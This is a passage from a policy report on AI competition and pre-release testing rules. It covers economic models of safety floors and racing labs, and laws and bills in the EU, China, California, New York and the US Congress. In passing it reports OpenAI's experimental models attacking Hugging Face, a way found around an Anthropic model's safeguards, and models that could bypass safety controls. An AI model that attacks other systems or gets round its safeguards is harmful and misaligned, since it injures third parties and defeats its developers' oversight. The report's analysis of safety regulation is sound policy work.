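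A minimum standard that required a full period of testing would only rule out these firms' more profitable choice. They might prefer a rule that let both firms try the product on a few customers and share what they learned. But this conclusion assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and withdrawal doesn't help if the first accident is a catastrophe. In these cases, what a firm learns from early release is worth little, so the case for waiting is stronger.

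### Floors on makers and adapters

Both firms in that model build a complete product. In practice, one company often makes a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Legislators then have to decide which company the minimum standard should cover.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari model this chain in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). The maker first sets the technology's safety level, and the adapter can then raise it. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. The cost of safety rises with the square of each company's contribution, so doubling a contribution quadruples its cost.

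In the basic example, the maker raises safety to 0.25 and the adapter raises it to 0.50. When the regulator requires only the adapter to reach 0.49, the final level falls to 0.49, even though the product exceeded that minimum before the rule.

If the companies split revenue equally, the maker stops contributing to safety because it knows that the adapter must reach 0.49 anyway or leave the market. The maker's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while the adapter, which now does all the safety work, earns about 0.005. Without the rule, the maker could not have done this, because the adapter would have stopped at a much lower level of safety and both would have earned less.

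The drop in safety is tiny in this example, but Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor will lower safety in their basic model however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. Safety does not drop if the floor is at or above the level the companies would have reached without it. A low standard for adapters, set as a cautious first step, may therefore be worse than no standard.

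A minimum standard that covers both companies can benefit both. With a floor of 0.5 for the maker and 1 for the adapter, the final level of safety doubles from 0.50 to 1, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies could not have achieved this through a voluntary agreement, because once the maker had done its part, the adapter would have profited by doing less than it had promised. Both companies have a reason to want the law because it makes the adapter's promise credible.

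These gains depend on customers who pay for safety, and customers have little reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger build a weapon. For such risks, a minimum standard for both companies could still raise safety, but the companies would gain less from it.

### When developers race faster instead

A minimum standard controls one thing that developers can cut, and they may respond by competing harder on another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines what happens when every developer must spend more on safety but can still choose its own speed.

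Gan puts three competing labs into the model from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Each lab divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers the period from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Danger rises with capability and with the speed of progress. But safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger at every later stage, so a delay can make development safer.

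A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out the value of all of them. A lab that speeds up alone adds only a third of the danger that all three would add by speeding up together, yet it improves its own odds of winning the market. A racing lab will therefore accept another month of delay only if the delay greatly reduces the danger. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. The month must reduce cumulative hazard by at least 0.083 for a racing lab to accept it, but by only 0.0025 under a common speed rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint value.

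Gan starts with labs that put 5 percent of their chips into safety research and then raises that share for all of them:

| Chips for safety research | Chips for capability research when labs race | Risk of catastrophe when labs race | Risk when a common rule also sets speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much safety research reduces the risk by about 21 percentage points. The reduction would be larger if the labs kept to their old speed. But when development is safer, another month of delay removes less danger, so each lab has less reason to wait.

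The common rule looks far better in the last column, but only because it almost stops capability research. At a 5 percent safety share, the labs would use only 0.06 percent of their chips on capability research, and the period would last 69 months instead of 18. Governments and companies may not accept that. If political resistance limits the delay to at most 12 months, the risk falls only to 47 percent. A demanding safety floor does fairly well by comparison, since a 25 percent safety share with no limit on speed brings the risk to 53.6 percent.

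One lab acting alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If it cuts capability research to the coordinated level of 0.06 percent, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the same limit would bring if it applied to all three labs. If the lab cuts capability research only to 10 percent, it achieves 30 percent of the reduction that a common 10 percent limit would bring.

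All these figures come from illustrative inputs. Gan took the 75 percent risk and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and states that they describe a scenario rather than estimate the real danger. In a second case, the risk at full speed is 25 percent and a common rule on speed reduces it to 3.8 percent, so the gap between racing and coordination is 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan does not report how a higher safety share would work in this milder case, so there is no figure to compare with the 53.6 percent.

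The assumption that labs earn nothing from serving customers during the period probably exaggerates how much they speed up, because it means they lose nothing by moving chips from customer services to research. At a 25 percent safety share, they put all their remaining chips into research. A real company needs revenue and could not go that far. It would still have a reason to speed up, but it would probably do so less.

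A safety budget also differs from a required test. If a lab must test a model only before public release, it can still do research at any pace, as in Gan's model. If it must also test the model before using it internally, it can't use the model for further research until the test is done. That kind of minimum standard would slow the race directly, and Gan's figures for a safety budget would understate the standard's effect.

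Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord leaves each company free to choose its speed, so in the model they race as fast as before. The audits could still reduce risk by making the companies spend more on safety, but the table shows a risk of 53.6 percent even with a 25 percent share for safety research.

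Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If each month of safety research yielded a quarter more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent with the labs' speed unchanged. But the labs would respond by racing faster, raising their research share to 61 percent, and the risk would fall only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. Turning the accord's controls into law would make them binding without changing this response. Gan does not model whether audits find dangerous systems, so an audit that could stop a release might reduce the risk by more than in these estimates.

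### How many developers are racing

The pressure to cut safety that a minimum standard has to overcome also depends on how many firms compete. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. They find that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry shifts towards speed and the danger rises.

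Once the number of firms passes a certain point, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. No firm would slow down alone, so appeals to self-interest can't stop such a race, though every firm might welcome a rule that bound them all.

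Gan finds a similar pattern with labs that each bring their own chips. Two labs put 11 percent of their chips into capability research and face a 53 percent risk, while three labs put in 50 percent and face a 75 percent risk. Four or five labs put in every chip that isn't reserved for safety, and the risk reaches 81 percent.

These results complicate the common objection that small developers can't afford to meet testing standards. If the cost drives some developers out, the remaining ones feel less pressure to rush. But neither model includes the higher prices customters might pay with fewer suppliers, so they can't show whether the public would gain overall.

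The number of firms also affects whether a government should subsidise safety work. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but make its arrival safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. A subsidy in a market with many firms would need strict conditions, or the firms would use it to develop AGI faster.

The two models differ on what one careful firm can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to slower and safer development should lead its competitors to slow down too, possibly to everyone's benefit. In Gan's model, when one lab shows a little restraint, rivals slow down if the commercial prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps anyway, but speed up if it is small. A minimum standard that binds every developer removes the need to guess which response will follow.

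### What rivals learn from test results

Many proposals would have developers publish their test results, which would also let rivals see how close the race is. Emery and colleagues compare races in which teams know each other's capability with races in which each knows only its own. A team that learns it is far ahead or far behind has less to gain from cutting safety, so it competes less, but two teams that learn they are nearly level may both cut safety to get in front.

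Whether openness makes a race safer depends on how much a small lead matters. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, even the smallest lead guarantees a win, and openness often makes the race more dangerous. In the model by Emery and colleagues, luck also affects the outcome, so a small lead only improves a team's chances. When luck matters enough, openness usually makes the race safer, because most teams see that cutting safety would gain them little.

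They also find more danger when a losing team's system, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each team then relies partly on the care of the others, and teams that are behind cut safety the most. This agrees with the experiment in which participants who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often. A minimum testing standard that covered only the leading developer would miss the teams with the strongest reason to cut safety.

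In Gan's model, labs that immediately shared every capability finding would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. Publishing only test scores can instead start a sprint, because rivals learn where a developer stands without getting the research that would help them catch up.

A regulator worried about such a sprint could collect capability results in confidence and publish safeguard test results, which reveal less about who is ahead. This choice matters most for models that developers are still testing or using internally, because rivals can measure a model's capabilities themselves once it is on sale.

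## Which laws in force require testing before release?

The economic models support a rule that sets a definite level every competitor must meet, but few laws do this. As of December 2026, the European Union and China require companies to test certain AI models or services before the public can use them, but only China sets pass marks. California requires its largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but lets them decide how much to test. New York will do much the same from January 1, 2027.

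The table gives the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, which lawmakers treat as a rough sign of how capable the model is.

| Rule | Who must comply | Testing before release | Who tests | After a bad result | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, normally above 10²⁵ operations | State-of-the-art evaluation, including simulated attacks | The company, usually with outside evaluators if it follows the EU's code | The company must reduce the risk; the European Commission can restrict or recall the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
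| China's generative AI measures | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | Question tests with fixed pass marks | The company or an assessor it hires, then officials | The service can't complete its filing or launch | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties start at $500 million in revenue | Whatever the company's plan promises | Whoever the plan names | Whatever the plan promises | $1 million per violation |
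| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same group as in California | Whatever the company's plan promises | Whoever the plan names | Whatever the plan promises | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 55 requires them to evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

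Article 55 sets no minimum number of tests or days of testing. Most of the detail comes from a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

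Under that chapter, a company must always examine four dangers: help with biological and similar weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the company can't find anyone qualified. The code's suggested 20 business days is about a month, so a minimum of that length would stop the decline in Bores's story only at the last step.

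Under the code, a company must also set its own limit for each risk in advance, justify those limits, and release the model only if it stays within them. The company reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but doesn't need the office's approval to launch.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to intervene after a model's release by demanding documents, testing the model itself, ordering the provider to reduce a risk, and restricting or recalling the model. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. These powers matter because companies don't set the "state of the art" standard themselves, and the Commission can tell a developer that its tests fall short of it. After only four months of enforcement, it is still unclear how much testing a developer must do to meet that standard.

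The 2026 amendments, part of the Digital Omnibus package, left Article 55 in place but delayed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of these systems will have to test them against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and complete a formal conformity assessment before putting them on the market. This is a clearer condition for release than anything in Article 55, although many providers will carry out the assessment themselves. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

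### China

China requires testing before release for some generative AI services. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before opening it to the public. Officials interpret this category broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots.

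A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, explains how to do the assessment. It took effect in November 2025 and grew out of a technical document that regulators had used since early 2024. The standard is formally a recommendation, but providers need to meet it to get through the filing. It has three main checks on a model's answers:

| Check | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
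| Are the answers acceptable? | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does the model refuse forbidden questions? | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer legitimate questions? | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last check stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, which a cautious developer might otherwise block entirely. The standard also requires reviewers to check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 96 percent of them acceptable.

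The question bank must cover 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", including incitement against the state, violence and pornography. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. None of the pass marks depends on whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer systems or escape its developer's control. The 2024 document advised providers to pay attention to these dangers but set no test for them.

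Pass rates like these would also work poorly for those dangers. A model that refuses 95 percent of 300 forbidden questions still answers 15 of them. A regulator may tolerate that for offensive remarks, but someone who wants to make a weapon may need only one good answer. Providers also assemble their own question banks and could choose easy questions, though officials also question the model.

Still, the Chinese system shows that a government can set a numerical minimum standard for testing and require every AI service offered to the public to meet it before launch. A provider can't get ahead of its rivals in mainland China by skipping the test for the listed risks. The measures exempt models that a company uses only internally, so they don't limit the earlier stages of the race.

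### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Such a company must publish a "frontier AI framework", follow it, and review it at least once a year.

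The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it assesses whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, how it uses outside testers, and how it reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The law defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It sets no minimum amount or quality of testing, so it does not forbid a framework that promises only a single day of tests. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of a 2025 draft that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans".

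A large developer must, by the time it releases a model, publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require it to use outside evaluators. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

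SB 53 doesn't forbid release after a bad result. But if a company has voluntarily promised in its framework to hold back a dangerous model, it must keep that promise, and the state attorney general can sue if it doesn't. The law also leaves in place any exceptions in the framework, such as OpenAI's clause on careless rivals. A company that used such an exception would still be following its framework, so the law doesn't constrain companies where competitive pressure is strongest.

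A company can also change its plan. It must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but no official can reject either. A developer can therefore test less next year, as long as it discloses the change and tells the truth about its risks and compliance.

The revenue threshold leaves another gap, because a well-funded start-up could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations long before it earns $500 million a year. It would have to publish basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses, but not a framework or test results. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though the model by Emery and colleagues suggests that these companies may have the strongest reason to cut safety.

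California had come closer to a release gate in 2024 with SB 1047. According to a summary on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, the bill dealt with models that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, and would have required a yearly outside audit from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was being used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

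California has since used older laws against careless testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, relies on the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that this led to the attack on Hugging Face. The models were still experimental at the time, so the report that SB 53 requires at release would have come too late to prevent the attack. A court could order changes well beyond a $1 million fine, but they would apply only to OpenAI and come only after the harm. A minimum testing standard would set requirements for every developer in advance.

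### California's laws on auditors

Newsom signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. They regulate people who check AI systems for others, but neither requires a developer to have anything checked.

California's SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with demonstrated skill in assessing AI risks. These organizations may charge the companies they assess market rates, but their pay can't depend on the result. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), companies don't have to hire one, or have their compliance with state law audited, to develop or deploy AI in California.

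AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of compliance with state law. They may not audit a company if they have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Whether these auditors would be reliable enough to support a minimum testing standard is a separate question.

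Earlier drafts of SB 813 gave developers stronger reasons to have their models checked. Under one version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a developer sued over an injury or property damage could have started with a presumption that it had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model. A 2026 draft would have had a state commission write minimum standards for assessing AI systems, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislature dropped both ideas. Courts may still consider an audit as evidence in a lawsuit over harm, but it doesn't settle the case. A developer that fears lawsuits might pay for an audit to have that evidence, but it can skip the audit if it is more worried about losing a month to a rival.

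The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed the two laws and warned of a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, Xinhua reported.

### New York

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 still contained the release gate Bores had described, a ban on deploying models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. Both requirements were later removed, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

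Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

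The remaining provisions resemble SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow a framework, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

New York adds one condition that large developers must meet before release. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or run a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every two years. It contains no test results. Davis Polk explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. The office will at least know which companies it supervises, and a later legislature could add a testing requirement to the registration system.

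### Why a self-written plan leaves the race in place

A law that enforces companies' own testing plans lets Company B keep testing for three months and launching first. It can also make Company A's position worse. If A's plan promises six months of testing, the attorney general can sue A for stopping after five, while B can lawfully stop after three. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less testing, and a cautious lawyer would advise A to do so.

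Such laws still do some good. They bar a company from secretly testing less than it has promised and from making materially false claims about catastrophic risk. They also let rivals see what each company has promised, which may be enough where firms would test if they knew others would too. But a firm that gains by testing less whatever its rival does will write a plan that promises less testing.

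The penalties are too small to change this. For a company at the $500 million threshold, a $1 million fine equals less than 18 hours of revenue. In the earlier example with a 55 percent chance of an unsafe product, a firm gained 0.08 of one period's full profit by skipping a test that its rival completed. If that profit were $1 billion, the gain would be $80 million, which is more than ten maximum fines in California. An EU fine could reach $900 million for a company with $30 billion in turnover. That would deter the firm if it saw more than a 9 percent chance of paying the full amount.

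Raising California's fines would not be enough, because a bigger fine would only give each company a stronger reason to follow whatever it had written. The state would also have to set the amount or quality of testing itself. It took a first step in November 2026 with the recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They call for the state, instead of the companies, to set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. Independent testers would check models during training and development as well as at deployment, which would cover the internal stage at which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

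These are proposals, and the announcement contains no minimum testing time or pass mark. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Even if California enacts a minimum testing standard, Congress could override it with a weaker national law.

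## What would the bills before the US Congress require?

Congress could set one testing standard for every developer in the country, but as of early December 2026 it had not passed any of the proposals before it. Neither of the two main bills introduced so far sets a minimum amount of testing or a result that a model must achieve before release. The most recent proposal comes closer to a minimum testing standard, but nobody has yet turned it into a bill.

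| Proposal | What it would require | Floor, release gate or reporting? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Developers take part in tests run by the Energy Department | A gate that depends on taking part, with no pass mark |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Large developers publish safety plans and undergo regular audits | Reporting, with outside checks |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Large developers follow safety plans that meet federal minimum requirements; outside verifiers assess the largest | Reporting, with outside checks; regulations could add a floor |
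| Senate draft, September 2026 | Developers take reasonable precautions against catastrophe | No fixed floor; a gate that officials could close |
| Cantwell framework, October 2026 | Government and outside groups test models continuously against federal standards | A floor; no decision yet on a gate |

### Testing by the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the developer takes part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. The developer would also have to give the department the model's code, training data and trained parameters on request.

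A developer that broke these rules would pay at least $1 million a day. Within 80 days, that would fully offset the $80 million gain from skipping a test in the earlier example.

The department's red teams would have to be as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and each developer would receive a report on the risks they found. But a developer could lawfully release its model even after a bad report. The bill doesn't specify how long the tests should last or whether they must finish before release. If the department insisted on completing its tests first, Companies A and B in Bores's story would both have to wait. If it let a company enrol and launch the next day, B would still launch first.

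Hawley and Blumenthal designed the program partly to gather evidence for later laws. Within 360 days of the bill's passage, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on certification and licensing. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A much broader draft from the office of Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes sections with the same titles as the core sections of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

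### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety plans, and violations could cost them up to $1 million a day. The draft would also block state laws on AI development for three years.

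DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft bill borrowed heavily from the California and New York laws, which let companies decide how much to test. The draft added outside audits, as a similar Illinois law does. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes these as twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. A company can easily release a model between audits that far apart. Anthropic launched three Claude models between September 2025 and February 2026, and no audit need have taken place between the first launch and the last.

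In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with three tiers of duties:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases the model, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A company must also publish and follow a safety plan, and pay for a yearly outside audit, if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years.
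- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, it must also hire a verifier licensed by the government.

The yearly audit checks whether a company followed its plan. The verifier judges whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough, and reports at least every six months. Under the bill, they are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model could be allowed to carry more risk.

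If the verifier finds a weakness, the developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the verifier would then have seven days to assess the explanation. The model could stay on sale in the meantime. The bill would fine a developer for denying the verifier access or failing to reply, but it sets no specific fine for rejecting the verifier's advice. The government's regulations must also cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might make some of the advice binding.

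Regulations under the bill could also set a minimum standard for testing. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety plans. The requirements must address how a company assesses each model and decides whether to release it, so the Under Secretary might be able to demand particular tests or a minimum testing period. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this rulemaking power as "narrow", and a company could challenge such a rule.

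### Emergency powers

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. Developers would still not need permission to release a model. But the power would cover models that a company is still testing or using internally, as OpenAI was when its models attacked Hugging Face.

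No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. At present the government has to improvise, as it did in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models after researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

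The "kill switch" bill, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies and fine a company up to $20 million a day for refusing. Like the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, these powers could limit the damage from a badly tested model, but they would not make anyone test for longer.

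### The Senate's competing plans

In September 2026 John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating another bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had published no text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what Reuters learned from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers would have a "duty of care" requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

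Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the negotiators were also debating whether the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions. A duty to be reasonable applies to every developer and can adapt to new dangers. But it is a weak remedy for a race if officials judge what is reasonable by what most companies do, because short tests would look reasonable once competition had shortened everyone's tests.

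The power to block a model would be stronger, but a developer could still launch whenever officials did not step in. Its benefit to a cautious company would depend on how often officials used it and what evidence they had. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. According to Stan, the main dispute is over who runs the tests.

Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not part of these negotiations. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the six-point framework she released in October. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would set safety standards for frontier models, including open-weight ones. Government and outside testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that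 developers met the standards. Models that have dangerous capabilities, or that could improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls, would face closer review.

Cantwell's framework is the closest of the five proposals to a testing floor, because a public body would set the standard and every covered developer would have to meet it. The framework doesn't yet make release conditional on meeting that standard. A committee aide said enforcement would be worked out later and might include civil or criminal penalties. If the only penalties were fines imposed after release, a company might still launch early and pay the fine.

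### OpenAI's request

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national AI safety rules before the end of its session. According to Stanciuc (2026), OpenAI wanted common protocols for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting, and monitoring for misalignment, which is behavior that departs from what a model's developers intended. It also asked for "alignment-evaluation gates", which would require developers to check for misalignment before deploying a model.

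OpenAI had already run an evaluation of this kind on Astra, and a law requiring models to pass one would make its rivals do the same. The law's effect would depend on who set the pass mark. If each company could decide whether its own model had passed, the law would add little to the companies' existing policies.

Anthropic's safety policy recommends measures for the whole industry that the company won't commit to adopting alone. But a company that wants rules for everyone may not support a particular bill. Industry, civil-society and labor groups all opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

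### Do testing rules protect the largest firms?

Critics of regulation often argue that minimum testing standards protect the leading companies, because large companies can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. OpenAI's request raises this suspicion. Stanciuc observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

Sponsors of the federal bills reply that small companies would be exempt. The June draft would have exempted start-ups and open-source developers from its reporting rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), while a California law on disclosing training data applies to developers of every size. Obernolte makes the same case for the FRONTIER Act in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, saying it focuses on the largest developers and most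 advanced models.

At these thresholds, the direct cost of testing is small. To enter the FRONTIER Act's second tier, a company must have spent $1 billion on AI. Renting the chips for OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would cost less than 0.2 percent of that. Delay could hurt a newcomer more. An established company can keep selling its older models during a month of testing, while a start-up with a single product may have nothing else to sell.

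Exemptions weaken a minimum standard, though, because developers that are behind may have the strongest reason to cut back on safety. The FRONTIER Act would cover some companies that California's $500 million revenue threshold leaves out. But it would not require a safety plan or an audit from a company with $40 million in revenue over three years, even if that company had spent several billion dollars on AI.

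The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no revenue threshold, so it would cover that company. But the Energy Department would run the tests, so a small developer would not have to build its own team of expert attackers. This may answer the entrenchment objection better than an exemption would, provided the department could test small companies' models as quickly as those of large ones.

### Can a law keep its tests up to date?

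A test written into a statute may soon miss new dangers or become too easy to pass. Most of the federal proposals therefore leave the details to an agency. Cantwell's framework would have NIST update its standards as risks change. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary review the minimum requirements every year, and a verifier would lose its license if new technology made its methods obsolete.

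Leaving tests to an agency has its own risks. An agency that can tighten a standard can usually loosen it too, and companies would have a strong reason to lobby for a looser one. The agency may also be slow. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for the first regulations, and a developer may release several new models in that time.

The rules on which models are covered can also become outdated. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, and some dangerous models may fall below the 10²⁶ threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise that number but not lower it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution. Both bills would make testing methods easier to update than the rules on which models need testing.

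### Could a national law lower the standard?

A federal law can override, or preempt, state laws. The White House supports preemption for AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and wants a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

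A patchwork of state laws makes compliance harder, but it doesn't necessarily restart a race to the bottom. A developer based in Texas has to meet California's standard to sell there, so one demanding state with a large market can set the minimum standard for most of the industry. If Congress replaced that state's law with a weaker one, developers could test less.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the floor set by state laws "into a federal ceiling". LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework, but advised Congress not to pass it without narrowing its override of state laws and somewhat strengthening federal powers (LawAI).

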